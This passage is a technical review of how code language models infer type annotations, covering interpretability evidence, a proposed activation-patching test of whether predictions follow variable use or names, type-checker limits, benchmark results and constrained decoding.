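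Even so, the models used many of the same neurons for all three forms. These neurons implement rules of thumb, an idea Naganna and colleagues take from earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues. One neuron might respond when the result lies in a certain range and another when it ends in a certain digit, and together they raise the probability of the right number. Types could work similarly, with one neuron raising the probability of `str` after `.upper()` and another that of `int` inside `range()`. The model would then be computing types from how values are used, though not in the way a compiler does, and it could fail on unusual combinations of operations.

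Naganna and colleagues also studied problems that a model solved in one form but not in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits.

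That is close to the latent-computation hypothesis for types, but the experiment doesn't quite establish it. The experiment copied activations at the last token from the later layers, where the answer to that sum may already be present, so the transfer may have delivered only the answer. A steering vector for types can't deliver the answer for a particular program, because the same vector is used for every program. The steering results are therefore stronger on this point.

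Switching neurons off can also mislead. In a preliminary test in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025), removing a set of neurons not tied to any one programming language, about 1% of those in Llama-3.1-8B, cut the model's code-generation score to zero in all five languages tested. These neurons are necessary for writing Python but not specific to it. If removing some neurons ruined type prediction, one would have to check that the model could still do other tasks.

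For step 4, steering shows that a change at the last token can change which type the model writes. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a more general signal of whether the code a model writes is correct. They found directions in the activations that reliably predict incorrect code. Steering along such directions fixed some errors but also broke some code that was already right. Success depended more on attention to the test cases in the prompt than on attention to the problem description. The equivalent finding for types would be that right answers depend on attention to the places where a variable is used.

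### How much of the path has causal evidence

| Step | Closest causal evidence | Size of model | Kind of program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link occurrences | Wu and colleagues; Gao and colleagues | 37.8 million parameters; small sparse models | Letters and digits; short Python snippets |
| Collect operations | Abdelsalam and colleagues, for program outputs | 7–8 billion | Short Python functions |
| Combine constraints | None for types; Naganna and colleagues for arithmetic | 1–8 billion | Sums in three forms |
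| Write the type | Lucchetti and Guha, by steering | 1–7 billion | Real Python and TypeScript files |

None of these studies traces the full computation from a variable's use to a type annotation. The clearest mechanisms come from the smallest models and the simplest programs, and the only evidence from real files concerns the last step. The results also can't be combined into a single mechanism, because they come from different models doing different tasks.

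### A patching test for use against name

The missing experiment is not especially difficult. It needs pairs of programs that differ in how they use a variable and in nothing else, such as these two:

```
def tag(a: ____, b):
    return a.upper() * b

def tag(a: ____, b):
    return b.upper() * a
```

The correct type for `a` is `str` in the first program and `int` in the second. The test should use pairs for which the model predicts both types correctly, since otherwise there is no difference to trace. The experimenter runs the second program through the model, saves the activation at `upper`, and copies it into the model's run on the first program.

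The word `upper` is in the same position in both programs, so patching it before the first layer changes nothing. If patching it in a later layer moves the answer from `str` towards `int`, the activation there must contain information about which variable the method belongs to. Suppose the model's preference for `str` over `int` is 4 in the first program and −4 in the second, and the patch brings it from 4 to −2. The recovery score is then $(-2-4)/(-4-4) = 0.75$, which would be strong evidence that the prediction depends on how the variable is used. If the score stays near zero, this information may be at another token, so one should also patch the tokens after `upper`.

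A second kind of pair keeps the use and changes the name, for example from `text` to `count`. Here one patches the name wherever it occurs. Changing it in one place only could break the link between the occurrences, and the answer might then change for that reason alone. The two hypotheses predict different results:

| What the patch brings in | If the type follows use | If the type follows the name |
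|---|---|---|
| Swapped roles, same names | The answer moves to the other type | Little change |
| A new name, same roles | Little change | The answer moves to the type the new name suggests |

Models probably use both program analysis and surface cues, in which case the scores would indicate how much weight each one has. Abdelsalam and colleagues' 45 sets of programs show that it is possible to build such program pairs with matching tokens.

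A model could pass this test by using a fairly shallow rule, that whatever stands directly before `.upper()` is a string. A harder version would add the line `m = a` and call `m.upper()`, so that the model also has to follow an assignment. Patching single attention heads, as Wu and colleagues did, could then show which heads carry the variable's identity to `upper` and which carry the result to the last token.

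The same patches would also test what steering does. One would steer a failing prompt that the steering vector corrects, while replacing the activations at the variable's uses with those from the program with swapped roles. If the steered answer changes to the other type, the vector has made the model rely on how the variable is used. If the answer stays the same, the model is probably getting the type from somewhere else, such as a remaining name or its memory of the file.

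## What the evidence is worth to people who rely on code models

A developer who wants type annotations doesn't need to know how a model arrived at them, because she can run a type checker on the result. Evidence about how the model predicts types is useful to her only if it helps with mistakes that the checker misses.

### What a checker catches and what it lets through

In the function `label`, the name `n` suggests the wrong type. A model that follows the name produces this:

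```
def label(n: int):
    return n.upper() + ":"    # error: int has no method upper
```

The checker reports the error because the annotation contradicts how the code uses `n`. So it catches a typical name-driven mistake, as long as the conflicting use is visible to it. It would not object to `Any`:

```
from typing import Any

def label(n: Any):
    return n.upper() + ":"

label(7)                      # accepted, but crashes when run
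```

A type can also be too broad without being `Any`:

```
def port(settings: dict) -> int:
    return settings["port"]

port({"prot": 8080})          # accepted, but crashes when run
```

Here `dict` allows any keys, so the misspelled one passes. A more precise type that lists the allowed keys would expose the mistake.

Unannotated code can hide types that are simply wrong:

```
def read_age(row):
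    return row["age"]

age: int = read_age({"age": "41"})    # accepted, but age is text
```

With its default settings, mypy treats the result of the unannotated `read_age` as `Any`, which is compatible with `int`, so it accepts the annotation on `age`. The annotation is false, and a later `age + 1` will crash. A checker tests whether annotations fit each other and the surrounding code, so a wrong annotation passes if nothing the checker analyses conflicts with it.

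### Predicted types in whole projects

Matching the programmer's annotations is quite different from passing the type checker. In *Do Machine Learning Models Produce TypeScript Types That Type Check?*, Yee and Guha (2023) converted 513 popular JavaScript packages to TypeScript, inserted the types that three models predicted, and ran the compiler. The models were DeepTyper and LambdaNet, which are neural networks built for type prediction, and InCoder, an early general code model that can fill in missing code in the middle of a file.

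| Result | DeepTyper | LambdaNet | InCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages with no errors | 21% | 9% | 19% |
| Files with no errors | 43% | 25% | 69% |
| Uninformative annotations in those files | about 60% | about 25% | about 40% |
| Predictions that match human annotations | 32% | 42% | 27% |

LambdaNet's types matched those of human programmers most often but passed the compiler least often. One reason may be that the other two models more often predicted uninformative types such as `any`, which rarely cause errors. InCoder's 69% would also fall to about 65% if one package with more than 400 files were excluded.

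Some wrong types also passed the compiler's checks. In a package for storing decimal numbers, DeepTyper annotated a true-or-false argument called `isLE` as a number, and the compiler reported no error because the function body works with either type. A checker can also detect that two parts of a program conflict without identifying which one is wrong. In another package, the compiler flagged two lines, but the annotation that needed fixing was on a third.

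These models are now mainly of historical interest. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TypyBench*, tested newer ones on 50 Python projects from which they had removed the annotations. They scored each prediction by its similarity to the programmer's type. For simple types $t$ and $t'$, the score is

$$s(t,t') = \frac{|\text{attrs}(t) \cap \text{attrs}(t')|}{|\text{attrs}(t) \cup \text{attrs}(t')|},$$

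where $\text{attrs}(t)$ is the set of operations that $t$ supports, leaving out those that all types share. So `int` and `float` score 0.6, while `int` and `str` score only 0.06.

The best models had nearly equal similarity scores, about 0.80, but their types caused very different numbers of mypy errors. GPT-4o's types caused an average of 366 errors per project and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's caused 127, compared with 142 for the programmers' own annotations. A low count can also result from missing types. Llama 3 8B's types caused only 188 errors, but it supplied only about half of the types.

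The models received one file at a time, which probably explains many of the inconsistencies. When Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4o the whole project, errors fell from 84 to 15, from 17 to 4 and from 6 to 0 in the three small projects they tried. The extra context also had a drawback, because similarity fell considerably in two of the three.

Later tools use a type checker or other program analysis while predicting types. *Co-Evolution of Types and Dependencies* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PyTIR, which runs a type checker after each round of predictions and searches for another type when it finds a conflict. If no type works, PyTIR writes `Any`. On 12 large projects, 84% of its types matched exactly, and it introduced about 46 errors per project, 93% fewer than earlier methods.

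General coding assistants also do well. In *Prompt Less, Infer More*, the assistant Aider reached up to 84% accuracy, compared with 69% for the best earlier specialised tool. Aider was expensive, at about \$58 for a 14,000-line project, partly because it queried the model even about functions that only return zero. SALT first uses rules to derive the types it can, then queries the model about the functions whose types would determine the most other types. It was 3.5% more accurate than Aider on average and cost about a quarter as much. With GPT-5.5, the saving was similar but the gain in accuracy was slight, so rules are still useful with a strong model.

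### Blocking type errors while the model writes

A checker usually runs after the model has finished. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, instead apply the type rules to each token as the model generates it. Let $s$ be the program so far, $t$ the token the model proposes, and $L$ the set of well-typed programs. Their method accepts $t$ only if

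$$\exists\, s' : \; s \circ t \circ s' \in L,$$

where $\circ$ joins pieces of text. In words, some continuation must still lead to a well-typed program. If none does, the method sets the token's probability to zero and draws another. An ordinary checker can't do this because it judges finished programs, and nearly every half-written program would fail.

One of their examples is this unfinished TypeScript function:

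```
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

`parseInt` requires a string, but `num` is a number. CodeLlama 34B continued `parseInt(num` with `, 10)`, which causes a type error. The constrained version tracks the type of `num` and searches for operations that turn a number into a string. It finds `.toString()`, so it blocks the comma and allows the dot, and the model then completes the call correctly.

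Mündler and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on short TypeScript problems. On average, 94% of the compilation errors in the models' code were type errors and 6% were syntax errors. Type errors here include undeclared variables, calls with too few arguments and functions that may end without returning a value, so the 94% doesn't measure how often models choose a wrong annotation.

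When the models wrote new programs, the constraint removed about 75% of compilation errors on one set of problems and 52% on the other. Perfect syntax checking would have removed only 9% and 5%. The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, for example from 69.5% to 71.2% for Gemma 2 27B on the first set. A program can have consistent types and still compute the wrong thing. The gain was larger, 37% in relative terms, when the models repaired programs that didn't compile.

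The method made generation about 40% to 50% slower. It also sometimes caused a model to keep extending an expression until time ran out.

The method would need an extension to fill in a missing annotation, because it checks only whether the text up to that point can be completed into a valid program. A function that takes an integer can always be given some valid body, so the method would accept `int` for `n` in a TypeScript version of `label`, even though the existing body rules it out. An ordinary type checker suits this case better because the rest of the program already exists. One could try the model's five most likely types in order and keep the first that passes. For `label`, this would reject `int` and accept `str`, if `str` is among the five.

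### Choosing between the remedies

| Remedy | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Check the finished code and repair it | A type checker and further attempts by the model | Vague types, and wrong types that conflict with nothing |
| Constrain each token | The model's token probabilities and special software for each language | Wrong types that the text so far allows, and faulty logic |
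| Change the model's activations or weights | Access to the model and examples of its failures | Any failure outside what the change happens to correct, since it guarantees nothing |

Checking and repairing is the easiest approach to adopt because it works with any model. *Automated Type Annotation in Python Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes the basic loop, in which the model annotates a program, mypy checks it, and the annotations are accepted once mypy reports no errors. *AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) used a similar loop on two private JavaScript codebases with 81,000 lines in total. It cleared all 633 initial type errors in 20 minutes, work that would take a person about a day. The tool also compares compiled output to check that its changes haven't altered the program's behaviour. However, clearing errors doesn't guarantee informative types, since `any` would clear many of them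 too.

Constrained decoding gives a firmer guarantee but is harder to deploy. Mündler and colleagues wrote over 11,000 lines of code to cover part of TypeScript, and they note that commercial services generally didn't expose the full token probabilities the method requires. Providers could build constrained decoding into their own services, as some already had for JSON.

Unlike the other remedies, steering and fine-tuning could in principle make the model choose the right type when several would pass the type checker. The evidence for this is still weak, since steering didn't make vague answers more precise. Neither method guarantees that a particular answer will type-check, so a team that used them would still want a checker.

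The remedies can also work together. A constraint excludes invalid tokens, but the choice among the valid ones still depends on the model's probabilities, so a better internal representation of types should lead to better choices. Gorgone and Carcassi similarly suggest in *TypeProbe* that the type information models learn could complement constrained decoding. Nobody can rely on this yet, because their probes don't show that a model uses the information.

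### Where reliance on names does harm

Names do most harm where they mislead the model and the checker has nothing to compare its answer with. Consider this function:

```
def load(user_id, cache):
    return cache.get(user_id)
```

Suppose user IDs used to be numbers but are now text. The name `user_id` still suggests `int`, and nothing in the function contradicts that. If `cache` has no annotation, mypy accepts both `user_id: int` and `user_id: str`, so it would miss the incorrect `int`, although it catches the mistake in `label`.

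Function arguments are the main difficulty, since their types often depend on calls elsewhere in the project. *PastaLean* (2026), which presents a tool that translates Python into the proof language Lean, reports that arguments were the hardest category for every type inference tool in its comparison. Typify, the rule-based tool by Aman and colleagues, got the exact type for 63% of variables but only 43% of arguments. An argument's name is often the best remaining clue to its type. For example, Dong and colleagues explain type inference with a function, `greet(name)`, that only inserts `name` into a greeting. Python can do that with any value, so they infer `str` from the names.

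This makes large migrations from untyped to typed code especially exposed. At the start, most of the project is unannotated, so the checker has few existing types to check against just when the model is adding the most. Yee and Guha report that Airbnb's engineers took more than two years to migrate 6 million lines to TypeScript, which gives an idea of how much code someone would have to review. Sun and colleagues also warn that one wrong type can distort later predictions that depend on it. SALT saves money by using one model answer to set the types of several functions, so a wrong answer could spread in the same way.

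Some code has few useful names. Developers often minify JavaScript before publishing it, which shortens variable names to one or two letters, and obfuscation tools remove meaningful names on purpose. Yee and Guha excluded minified code from their packages, so their success rates shouldn't be applied to it. Generated code, such as a translator's output, often contains names like `tmp0`. Although Lucchetti and Guha's edits are artificial, they look much like such code, so their failing prompts are relevant to teams that maintain it.

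Misleading variable names may interfere with type prediction even when the code states the types. Gorgone and Carcassi tested their probes on annotated Python whose variable names contradicted the annotations. The error rate for argument types rose from about 1.5% to 23.5% in CodeLlama and to 17.5% in SantaCoder. The test measured what a probe can read rather than what the models would write, but it is a reason not to rely on a few correct annotations nearby to protect a model from bad names.

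Unfamiliar code is harder to assess. Dong and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.705 on projects created before 2024 and 0.649 on later ones. They suspect the models had seen more of the older projects during training. That seems likely, although newer projects may also differ in subject and style.

### Is testing the output enough?

There is a strong case for judging a model by its behaviour alone when it is used for ordinary annotation work. Most wrong annotations in Python don't change how a program runs, so a mistake usually confuses a developer rather than causing an outage. A team can also measure the risk on its own code, without looking inside the model, by checking how often renaming an argument turns a right prediction into a wrong one.

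The objection to such a test is that it covers only the code the team tried. If the project later adds machine-generated files, the old score may no longer apply. Two models with equal scores can also fail on different code, and a team that knew how each model produces its answers could predict where. Lucchetti and Guha add that as developers rely more on models, the models' errors could compromise the security of entire systems. This matters less for type annotations than for other uses of code models, where an error about what a program does can lead to a harmful change that still passes the type checker.

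The objection is right in principle, but the internal evidence doesn't yet provide the predictions it requires. Steering can correct many answers already known to be wrong, but it doesn't help a developer identify which answers to distrust. The most useful practical warning, that renaming a variable can change the predicted type, came from testing outputs. It makes sense to use checkers and renaming tests now, and to treat research on mechanisms as work that may help later. That research would start to help developers if a signal from the activations could flag wrong types that pass the checker, and do so better than the probability the model assigns to its own answer.

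### Small models and current commercial models

The steering and probing experiments used small models, so we can't conclude from them that a current commercial model relies on names to the same degree, or that it has a dormant mechanism for predicting types. Behaviour can change a lot with size, even within one model family. In Mündler and colleagues' tests, out of 636 programs, Gemma 2 produced 103 with compilation errors at 2 billion parameters and 15 at 27 billion.

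Commercial models also lost a lot of accuracy on TF-Bench without the names, so we can't assume that large models are free of the problem.

Commercial models also work under different conditions. A coding assistant can search the project, run a type checker and revise its work, so it may succeed where a model answering at once from a single file would fail. Outsiders can run renaming tests on such a system as a whole, but if the model's weights are private, generally only the company that owns it can repeat the steering and probing experiments.
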